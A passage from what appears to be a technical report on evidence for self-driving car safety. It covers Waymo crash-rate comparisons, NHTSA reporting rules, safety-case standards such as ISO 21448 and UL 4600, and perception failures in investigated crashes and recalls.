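IIHS corrected for under-reporting by reducing the driverless crash count, rather than raising the human count as Waymo does. Its researchers removed duplicates and events that were not crashes on public roads, which left 736 crashes involving several companies. They then judged which of these a reasonable person would have reported to the police. A crash in which an airbag deployed qualified, while one in which a person complained of pain but left the scene did not. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo driving without a human, over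 about 50 million miles.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Based on Waymo's 64 crashes, the Poisson interval for the reduction is roughly 60% to 76%. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's current figure of 82%. The two teams handled the reports differently and covered different periods, so their agreement is good evidence that the advantage is real.

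IIHS and Waymo agree less about San Francisco, where IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more, on a small sample. Police-reportable crashes include many without injuries, so the San Francisco figure does not contradict Waymo's 90% figure. It suggests that Waymo's cars are much better at avoiding injuring people than at avoiding collisions in general.

Insurance claims are another check, because they do not depend on what drivers tell the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied claims over 25 million driverless miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human-driven cars overall and 90% lower than for cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, so the safety features of newer cars explain little of the difference.

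All of this applies to one company. IIHS also found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and ten involving Zoox, two other driverless-taxi companies, but could not calculate a crash rate for either because neither had published its mileage.

### Deaths and sample size

Deaths are the outcome people fear most, and the crash record is weakest there. Suppose human driving causes 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a figure often used for American roads as a whole. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous, the chance of it driving *n* miles without a death would be e^(−λ*n*), where λ is 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is lower, that chance has to fall to 5%:

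e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost the required distance, but that distance assumes nobody has died. With one death the fleet needs about 435 million miles, and with two about 580 million. Waymo gives no separate count of deaths and says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. The 1.09 figure also includes freeways and country roads. A fair benchmark for city streets would be different, and a lower one would require even more miles.

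Even a much safer fleet could easily fail this test. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have an average of 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, and only a 22% chance of having none. A fleet five times as safe would have a 55% chance of having none. The absence of proof after 275 million miles is therefore weak evidence against a system, and mainly reflects how rare deaths are per mile, even with people driving.

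Older miles also count for less after a software change. Waymo's total had passed 220 million miles by March 2026 (Quartz, 2026), which implies about four million miles a week in the following three months. At that pace, driving 275 million miles on a single version would take about 16 months. Waymo instead pools the miles from all its versions. It argues that researchers have long done this with other safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking, where studies often combine several manufacturers. It also points out that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown.

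Pooling data across versions is reasonable if each version is at least as good as the last, but that is part of what the crash record is supposed to show. A new version that was much worse at seeing cyclists would at first barely change a total based on 271 million miles.

Injury crashes are more common than deaths, so they can reveal a problem sooner. Over eight million miles, which Waymo drives in about two weeks, human drivers would have about 30 injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark, while Waymo at its usual rate would have about five. A new version that was as bad as human drivers would be noticeable within a month. Extending this to deaths requires assuming that whatever prevents injuries also prevents deaths. That is plausible where the benefit comes from not driving drunk or speeding, but less certain for a rare perception failure at high speed.

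Waymo also fills the gap with simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but it is still a test, and its value depends on how realistic the simulator is.

### What companies must report

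Most of these figures come from reports required by NHTSA's Standing General Order. Before NHTSA issued the order in 2021, it often learned of such crashes from the news or the police. A company must report a crash if the system was on at the time or within the 30 seconds before. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the current rules, which took effect on 16 June 2025 under the order's third amendment.

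| Crash | Automated driving system | Driver-assistance system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within five days | No report |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car was the only vehicle or did the striking | By the 15th of the following month | No report |

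The new $1,000 threshold excludes many small collisions in which another driver bumped a stationary driverless car, because NHTSA found that reports of these rarely led to further action. A drop in reports after June 2025 may therefore reflect the new rule as well as safer driving.

NHTSA also needs periodic permission from the White House budget office to collect the reports. In May 2026 it asked to continue for another three years. Several of the 14 public comments it had received proposed wider reporting, but it decided to leave the order unchanged. The agency is separately drafting a regulation that would make the reporting permanent.

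The order works well as an early warning system, which is its purpose. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance between June and the end of 2025. Follow-up with companies between June 2025 and July 2026 contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

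The crash record works less well for measuring safety. Its most serious gap is the missing mileage, since nobody can calculate a company's crash rate without it. In its comments on the renewal, IIHS asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports. Waymo volunteers its figures, but a company with a poor record has little reason to do the same.

Reports can also be incomplete. A company must file a report even if it has not verified what happened. It must later pass on any new information it receives, but it does not have to seek it out. Under-counting is worse for driver assistance, because private owners have most of those cars and the maker may never hear about a crash. NHTSA notes that a maker whose cars send back detailed data can appear to have more crashes than one whose cars do not.

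Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026), Consumer Reports objected that the public needs such details to understand how a crash occurred. These fields also matter most for matching crashes with test failures. To find out whether a fog failure found in testing also happens on the road, a researcher has to know which software was running, whether the car was supposed to be driving in fog, and what the car did.

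The crash record also omits near misses. A car that detects a pedestrian very late and stops half a metre short of her has had a serious perception failure, but the company need not report it because the car hit nothing. NHTSA decided that requiring such reports would add to the burden on companies, although it can still consider incidents without a crash when it looks for defects. The agency's list of published data also doesn't include the internal cause of a crash. The files cover the vehicle, the road and what the car hit, but they show whether the system detected the object only if the written account mentions it.

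Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars there to report any crash that causes death, injury or property damage of any amount, according to IIHS. These reports include small collisions that the federal rule now omits, and researchers have compared the reports with simulated collisions. But a report gives no mileage, and it describes the crash from outside, so it rarely shows which part of the software failed.

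Companies testing in California have also filed annual disengagement reports, which list the times the automation switched off or the test driver took over. These reports give test mileage and a short cause for each disengagement, which can be a perception error, so they come closer than any crash report to recording near misses. But they are a poor measure of safety, because a cautious test driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, companies describe causes in their own words, and a driverless taxi has no test driver to take over.

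### A good average can hide a defect

The main objection to relying on the crash record is that an excellent average can hide a serious perception defect. Suppose Waymo's cars were bad at seeing people in thick fog, and had ten times the human injury-crash rate in the one mile in every thousand that was foggy. Their overall rate would rise from 0.67 to about 0.71 per million miles, and their advantage over human drivers would slip from 82% to 81%, changes too small for anyone to notice the defect from the total.

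A low crash rate can also have causes other than good perception. The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, asleep, speeding or looking at a phone, and a computer avoids all of that regardless of how well it detects objects. It could therefore crash less often than the average driver while detecting objects less reliably than an attentive one. Waymo compares its software with an attentive, unimpaired driver in its collision-avoidance research, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

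The crash record covers only conditions that the fleet has driven in. Waymo's five cities get almost no snow, so the 271 million miles provide no evidence about snow on a lidar. The main comparison also excludes freeways. Quartz reports that analysts have a similar reservation because Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

Those who favour the crash record reply that individual reports can be examined as well as the average. In the fog example, the defect would cause about ten injury crashes over 271 million miles, and ten reports of people hit in fog would stand out. NHTSA reads the reports partly to find such patterns, and the recalls suggest that this works. Supporters also argue that a defect too rare to affect the total does little harm compared with the crashes the cars prevent. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute,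 in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

The reply is convincing about total harm, which matters most in deciding whether a city is better off with these cars. But the crash record is less useful for finding defects. The pattern of crashes in fog appears only after people have been hurt, and outsiders may not be able to see it if the company has redacted the written accounts. They would also need to know how many miles the fleet drove in fog to tell whether ten crashes were a lot. Waymo itself uses a set of tests and acceptance criteria, not the crash record, to decide whether new software is safe enough to release. It uses the crash figures later to check whether that decision was right.

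## The case for a structured safety argument

A developer cannot decide from a test result or a crash rate alone whether a car is safe enough to release. The failures that Delecki and colleagues found in simulated rain are not enough to predict how many people a car would hit, which also depends on how often it rains that hard, whether the car slows down and whether anyone is in its way. A crash rate measures actual harm, but only after people have been hurt.

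Safety engineers therefore want developers to connect the two kinds of evidence in a safety case, where the developer names the hazards, explains why the tests show that each one is rare or under control, and commits to checking that prediction on the road. An outsider can then examine every step. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo call it a "false choice" to judge a car either by its overall injury rate or by its behaviour in particular situations. A car can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

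UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to other industries, which often adopted it after disasters such as the one on the Piper Alpha oil platform. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which is about AI systems in general, lists four parts: an objective (such as keeping risk below a threshold), the arguments, the evidence, and the scope within which the case holds. The argument has to be about the outcome, so a list of good practices is not enough. Someone who has run 10,000 fog tests still has to explain why passing them makes the car safe enough.

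### ISO 21448 and its four areas

A car can be dangerous even when no part is broken. For example, a working camera can miss a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers dangers of this kind. Faults such as a dead camera or a software bug are covered by a separate standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), ISO 26262.

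ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, and *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains its two forms. In a performance insufficiency, the technology is not capable enough, as when a camera cannot pick out a person in fog. In a specification insufficiency, the engineers left something out of the specification, perhaps by assuming that people cross only at crosswalks.

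The weakness stays harmless until a triggering condition, such as fog, activates it. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), one component then produces a wrong output, which contributes to hazardous behaviour by the whole car. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues add that harm occurs only if someone is exposed to the hazard and nobody controls it in time. If a car on an empty road brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, for example, no one gets hurt.

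ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| Area | Known? | Hazardous? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | A pedestrian crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car stops |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | A pedestrian crosses in thick fog, and tests show that the car detects her late |
| 3 | No | Yes | A pedestrian carries a large mirror that hides her from the car, and nobody has tested this |
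| 4 | No | No | A pedestrian wears a costume that nobody has tested, but the car would stop |

Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, explain what the standard requires in the hazardous areas. In area 2, the developer must evaluate the risk and change the system until the risk is acceptable, which may mean a better detector or a restriction such as not driving in thick fog. Area 3 is harder because nobody can list the scenarios in it, so the developer must show by statistical testing that the car is unlikely enough to encounter one. The size of an area reflects the number of scenarios in it, not the risk, so one common scenario in area 2 can matter more than a thousand rare ones.

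Stress tests move scenarios from area 3 to area 2, and repairs move them on to area 1. The scheme also helps interpret a match between test failures and road failures. If a car crashes because of a failure its developer had already found in testing, the developer misjudged the risk, failed to fix it, or accepted a small risk. If the failure is new to the developer, the search for unknown scenarios missed it. These problems call for different remedies, so an investigator needs to know both what caused the crash and what the developer had found before it.

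ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, which fall under a cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. An attacker's stickers on a stop sign would therefore probably come under ISO/SAE 21434 and fading from the sun under ISO 21448, even if the same weakness in the detector causes both failures. Tests on cracked glass, like those of Prabhakar and colleagues, fit ISO 21448 well because ISO gives the optical properties of the windscreen as a factor in judging a camera.

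The standard leaves the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), it sets no limit on the number of hazardous scenarios or the probability of meeting one, and instead suggests 16 methods for judging the remaining risk. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) also finds some of the definitions circular. The standard defines hazardous behaviour as the result of functional insufficiencies, and a functional insufficiency as a limitation that contributes to hazardous behaviour. Two engineers could follow the standard and still disagree about whether a late but successful stop belongs in area 1 or area 2.

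### UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083

According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not sufficient for cars at Levels 3 to 5, partly because machine-learning models behave probabilistically. Newer documents cover some of what these standards miss.

UL, an American safety organisation, publishes UL 4600, now in its third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). It applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, not to driver-assistance systems such as FSD (Supervised). It gives developers long lists of topics to consider in a safety case but lets them choose the tests. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) examined an early version and found that it prescribed no perception tests. However, developers had to give at least the rates of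 missed objects and phantoms to support a claim that perception works acceptably. UL revised its requirements for sensors and object tracking in 2022.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (first edition, December 2024, current), adapts the older ISO standards to machine learning. In a learned model, training data partly replace the written specification used for ordinary software. Engineers can write that the car must detect wheelchair users, but the detector will do so reliably only if it has learned from suitable examples. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore covers how to design, check and maintain datasets, and how to retrain and re-approve a model after problems on the road. ISO decided against detailed requirements because uses of AI vary so widely and change so fast, so each project needs its own safety argument. The other standards still cover hazard analysis.

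ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, covers the whole car at Levels 3 and 4, from choosing an acceptable level of risk to monitoring the car on the road. An annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to driverless cars. ISO published the current, first edition of ISO/TS 5083 in April 2025 and exempts systems that were already in operation or under development then. The exemption probably covers most of the driverless cars now carrying passengers. ISO has marked ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 for revision, so their details may change.

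### How Waymo and Philip Koopman approach the argument

Waymo wrote in June 2025 that the industry had no consensus on how a company should show that its cars are ready. Waymo has published its method but not its safety case. In their 2025 paper, Favarò and colleagues set out twelve criteria for releasing new software, each of which forms a branch of the safety case. Waymo has to argue that each criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the software meets it.

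Several of Waymo's criteria concern driving. In collision-avoidance tests, other road users create a dangerous situation, and Waymo compares its software with a model of an attentive human driver. It sets a minimum score for each group of scenarios. Waymo also predicts the crash rate per million miles from real and simulated events, and separately examines behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists. The remaining criteria include cybersecurity, engineering processes and monitoring after release.

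The specialists who run each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. Besides approving or rejecting the software, the board can exclude driving in denser fog, cap the fleet's mileage, or release the software gradually and allow more driving in some cities than in others. These restrictions limit exposure, so a wrong prediction does less damage. No criterion outranks the others, although Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has blocked a release.

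Philip Koopman, a safety researcher who helped to develop UL 4600, also favours safety cases but criticises how companies argue for safety. *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), a podcast episode, sets out objections to relying on crash records. The main ones are that the software changes and that a good record does not prove safety in new cities or on a much larger scale. Driverless taxis also travel empty between fares, which lowers their rate of injury crashes because nobody is aboard to be hurt. On this view, a developer has to re-examine the safety argument whenever the software or the place changes, even if the crash record is excellent.

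Koopman and Waymo differ over adding up risks. Koopman's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that UL 4600 requires the total risk to be acceptable and highly recommends summing the individual risks. Waymo predicts an overall crash rate but holds that nobody can yet combine every source of harm into one number, so its reviewers use judgement to weigh the twelve criteria together.

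Even a rough sum of the risks guards against accepting many small ones that add up to a large one, though Waymo is probably right that many of the inputs are too uncertain to add precisely. Suppose engineers accept 200 separate risks, each expected to cause one injury crash per 100 million miles. Each looks negligible, but together they would cause two injury crashes per million miles, three times Waymo's current rate.

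### A worked claim: stopping for a pedestrian

Suppose a developer claims that its car, driving at 30 mph on a dry road, can stop for any pedestrian who is visible in time. To support the claim, the developer has to work out how far away perception must pick her up. The car travels at 13.4 m/s. Assume that it takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at a steady 6 m/s²:

- Reaction distance: 13.4 × 0.5 = 6.7 m
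- Braking distance: 13.4² / (2 × 6) = 15.0 m
- Stopping distance: 6.7 + 15.0 = 21.7 m

The system must therefore be tracking the pedestrian reliably by the time she is 21.7 metres away. If tracking starts at 15 metres, the car has only 8.3 metres left to brake after it reacts, and it hits her at about 20 mph. The system must first detect her even earlier, because a tracker needs time to confirm an object. If that takes another half a second, it must detect her when she is at least 28.4 metres away.

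The calculation links perception errors to a hazard. A missed frame at 60 metres does not affect the claim, but a run of misses between 28 and 22 metres could invalidate it. The claim does not cover someone who steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, because at this speed even perfect perception would come too late. To cover that case, the developer needs a separate claim that the car slows down where parked vehicles block its view. Favarò and colleagues' 2023 paper gives a rule of this kind as an example of a safeguard.

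In safety engineering, a defeater is a finding that would undermine a claim. Each part of the stopping claim has its own evidence and defeaters.

| Part of the claim | Supporting evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The system tracks visible pedestrians before 21.7 m | Recorded encounters, and stress tests in every kind of light and weather the car may drive in | Too many late detections in one condition, such as low sun |
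| The car reacts within 0.5 s | Timed closed-loop tests and logs from the road | Longer delays on crowded streets, where the computer has more objects to process |
| The car brakes at 6 m/s² | Track tests with worn tyres and a full load | Weaker braking on some dry surfaces, such as loose gravel |
| Late tracking stays rare in service | Fleet logs, crash reports and near misses | A rise after a software update, or a crash that investigators trace to late tracking |

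The claim would need to change for wet roads. If rain halves the car's deceleration to 3 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 36.6 metres. The developer can either show that perception works at that distance in rain, or make the car slow to about 22 mph so that it can still stop within 21.7 metres.

The developer also has to put a number on "reliably." To show with 95% confidence that the system is late for fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a late detection, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Stress tests can supply enough encounters in fog, but the developer has to weight the results by how often encounters happen in fog on the road. Suppose the system is late for one pedestrian in 100 in fog and one in 100,000 otherwise, and that one encounter in 1,000 happens in fog. Fog then accounts for half of all late detections. The one-in-100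 figure could come from tests, but the share of encounters in fog has to come from road data.

That share can also mislead if the developer measures it carelessly. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 requires developers to consider whether a triggering condition and a scenario tend to occur together. The share of miles driven in fog may be the wrong figure here if fog is most common early in the morning, when few people are out walking.

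An auditor would ask where the 0.5 seconds and the 6 m/s² came from, what rate counts as "reliable", and which software version produced the results. The auditor could also challenge the 21.7 metres, because the NIST researchers used a dry-road stopping distance of 25.55 metres at the same speed. The auditor would also want to know how the developer chose the test scenes and to see proof that the model had not trained on them.

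A careful auditor would expect the developer to break the average down by light, weather and the pedestrian's size and clothing, and to list every late detection with what engineers did about it. The auditor would also need the rate of phantom detections, because a system that brakes for every shadow could satisfy the stopping claim and still cause rear-end crashes.

### Arguments written to persuade

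The company that wants to release a car usually writes the argument for releasing it. Favarò and colleagues (2023) respond to a criticism by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warns that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Writers may look for evidence that supports their conclusion, often after the system is finished, and leave out the rest. *Safety cases for frontier AI* reports the related criticism that safety cases give false assurance because they are very difficult to write or review well. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that UL 4600 also leaves the definition of "safe" to whoever writes the safety case.

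This could easily happen with the stopping claim. If the developer assumed braking of 8 m/s² instead of 6, the required distance would fall to 17.9 metres, and a detector that had failed would pass. The arithmetic would still be correct, and the document would look just as rigorous.

Independent review is one safeguard. At Waymo, a team that does not run the tests writes the safety case, the testers check it for accuracy, and another reviewer looks for bias. All of them work for the company, so TÜV SÜD's outside audit matters. EVMagz reports that the auditors checked the programme against an industry consortium's best-practice guide and ISO 15026-2, a standard for systems and software assurance. Such an audit can find a missing step or an unsupported claim, but it may not reveal that a threshold is too lenient. The public cannot judge the thresholds either, because the 2025 paper gives no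 numerical targets for the twelve criteria. It explains that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure.

Developers can also state in advance what would defeat each claim. Waymo added columns to its template for limitations and counter-arguments beside each claim, to reduce confirmation bias. Under counter-arguments, authors record the alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. This is useful but weaker than naming a result that would make the company withdraw the claim. If a developer has written that more than one late detection per 1,000 pedestrians in any permitted weather defeats the claim, it cannot easily dismiss such a result later.

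The most convincing reply is to check the argument while the cars are in service, because a company cannot pass that check by writing a better argument. UL 4600 requires developers to monitor safety performance indicators and act when the car violates them, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024). For the stopping claim, a good indicator would be the share of pedestrians the car began tracking too late to stop for. Such events should be much more common than injuries, so developers could notice a fault before it hurt anyone.

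An indicator can be faulty, though. Ratiu and colleagues find that the reasons an indicator supports safety often go unstated, and they propose monitoring whether indicators work as expected. Such monitoring matters here because a car that never detects a pedestrian cannot log a late detection. To catch such cases, the developer would need another source of information, such as people who review a sample of the recordings.

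## Perception failures in investigated crashes and recalls

Most crash reports describe the collision but not what happened inside the software. In about ten cases, though, investigators or companies have published enough to show roughly what went wrong there. In six of them, the car detected the hazard but then misjudged what it was, where it would go or how much it mattered.

The best evidence comes from the NTSB, the federal board that investigates serious transport accidents, because it examines a car's logs independently, whereas companies write their own recall reports. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update, which the company has often installed before it files the report. The report form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo marked it "not reported" in its recalls over a towed truck, a utility pole and gates, and left it blank in later ones.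 Readers have to infer which step failed from the company's description of the defect.

### Uber's pedestrian crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with an experimental automated driving system (ADS) and an operator behind the wheel. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her and what path it had predicted for her.

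| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
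| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. Going by the speeds in the log, the car was about 110 metres away when radar first detected her. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its increase to 5 m/s² per second, so stopping from 45 mph would have taken about 42 metres. The car was still about 50 metres away when it first classified her as a bicycle.

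The software did not brake because it kept predicting that the pedestrian would stay out of the car's way. Each time it reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was moving sideways. It assumed that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

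When the software finally determined that she was in the car's path, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software then began only a gradual slowdown, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard when it could no longer avoid a collision. The car hit her at 39 mph. Within Uber's braking limits, removing the delay would have lowered that speed only to about 35 mph. But the Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, and if it had braked that hard immediately, it might just have stopped in time.

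The operator was the main safeguard against such errors, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. The Volvo's own collision-avoidance system was also off because it was designed to deactivate during Uber's tests.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This was Uber's own claim about a crash it had already studied in detail, so it is weak evidence about how the software would treat other pedestrians.

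This system would probably have done well on a model-level test that counted only missed objects, because it detected Herzberg, under changing classes, for over five seconds. A test that also scored classes would have revealed the misclassifications but not their consequence, because the software lost her tracking history at a later step. To see the whole failure, a tester would have needed a closed-loop test in which someone pushed a bicycle across the road.

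### Wrong predictions about detected vehicles

In early 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi ran into the back of a city bus at about 10 mph. The bus had pulled out from a stop and then halted, which Cruise called reasonable and predictable. It was an articulated bus, with two sections joined by a flexible connection. According to the recall, as quoted by CDLLife, the car perceived both sections at first, but then the rear section completely hid the front one. Cruise said the software then predicted the bus's movement from how it expected the hidden front section to behave, and braked too late.

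The software relied on a section of the bus it could no longer see, even though the back of the bus was right in front of it. Keeping track of hidden objects is normally useful, because a pedestrian who walks behind a van is still there. Cruise linked the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023 and installed a fix on 25 March. It found no other collisions with the same cause.

Two Waymo cars made a different prediction error in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes both collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion and covers 444 vehicles.

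Waymo called such an encounter "exceptionally rare", which is believable, since the pickup was at a persistent angle and not following directly behind the tow truck. But two cars with the same software made the same mistake within minutes, where two human drivers might well have reacted differently. The Poisson calculations used for crash rates assume that events are independent, and events caused by the same software fault are not. The effect on Waymo's overall injury rate is probably small, but a defect can produce several incidents in a day if many cars pass the same unusual scene.

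### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for such a bus, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and traces this behaviour to two parts of the software that worked badly together.

Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to get out of the way. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions.

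The car had recognised the bus and begun to yield to it, so a test of bus detection on thousands of stored images could have missed the problem. The rule about priority vehicles had been present before the August release without causing this behaviour. The case illustrates why Koopman wants developers to re-examine the safety argument after every software change.

Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, but its cars continued to pass school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the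 bus, and nobody crashed.

The remote worker, not the car's perception software, made the decisive mistake in that incident. It is less clear why the software needed help, since the bus had strobing red lights and the weather was good. Requesting human help in uncertain cases is a sensible design, but it makes safety depend partly on how well a remote worker reads the scene.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to check whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the update. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one where a car started moving while a student was crossing in front of it, and schools in Atlanta had recorded six.

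NHTSA has not yet established what caused the incidents after the fix. The old fault may have remained in some situations, remote assistants may have given more wrong answers, or the cars may have failed to detect a stop arm. Only the last would be a perception failure, so it is too early to count the incidents as evidence about perception.

### Misjudged obstacles and road closures

A car can detect an obstacle and still underestimate the danger of hitting it. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 vehicles and lists four conditions that had to occur together:

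- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. A car needs this kind of estimate so that it does not brake hard for an empty plastic bag. The software had evidently detected the pole, since it gave it a score, but the score was too low. This is a perception failure, but detection tests do not usually measure it. They check whether the software reports an object's position and class correctly, and it might have reported both correctly for the pole.

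The map should have been a backup when the software scored the pole incorrectly. Waymo fixed both the scoring and the map by updating its software and adding hard road edges around poles to its maps. Testing perception and mapping separately could miss a crash like this, because the software may cope with a gap in the map as long as it scores the pole correctly.

Waymo cars also hit gates and chains. NHTSA asked Waymo about seven such collisions, and Waymo disclosed nine more, for a total of 16 between December 2022 and December 2024. None caused an injury. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 vehicles, attributes the collisions to how the software detected the object or how it responded, but does not divide the 16 between these causes. Poor detection is plausible for a chain, which returns few laser points and fills few pixels in a camera image. But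 a car could also have detected a chain clearly and treated it as harmless, as happened with the pole.

Waymo had identified these barriers as an area for improvement and started work on updates before NHTSA began its examination. Under ISO 21448, this was an area 2 hazard, meaning it was known but not yet under control. Waymo kept its cars on the road during the work, perhaps because the collisions were minor. A known failure can therefore still appear in the crash record if the developer considers the risk tolerable while it prepares a repair. An outsider who sees only the collisions might wrongly conclude that Waymo had overlooked the problem.

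The latest recalls follow a similar pattern. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It correctly detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but then wrongly drove in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. As an interim measure, Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding, and in May it was still developing a permanent fix. The planning models in *ExceptionDrive* also steered into road hazards, although they may not have detected them.

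At least some of the incidents in which Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones involved recognition failures. In six events in Phoenix in April 2026, the cars drove past ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars did not recognise the signs, which is the clearest description of a perception failure in any of these recalls. On 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

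Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of events and recalled 3,871 vehicles. By 29 June 2026, all its driverless cars had software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when it may be in one. The last change is useful even if recognition remains imperfect, because the software no longer has to confirm a construction zone before the car slows.

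### Tesla's FSD in glare, fog and dust

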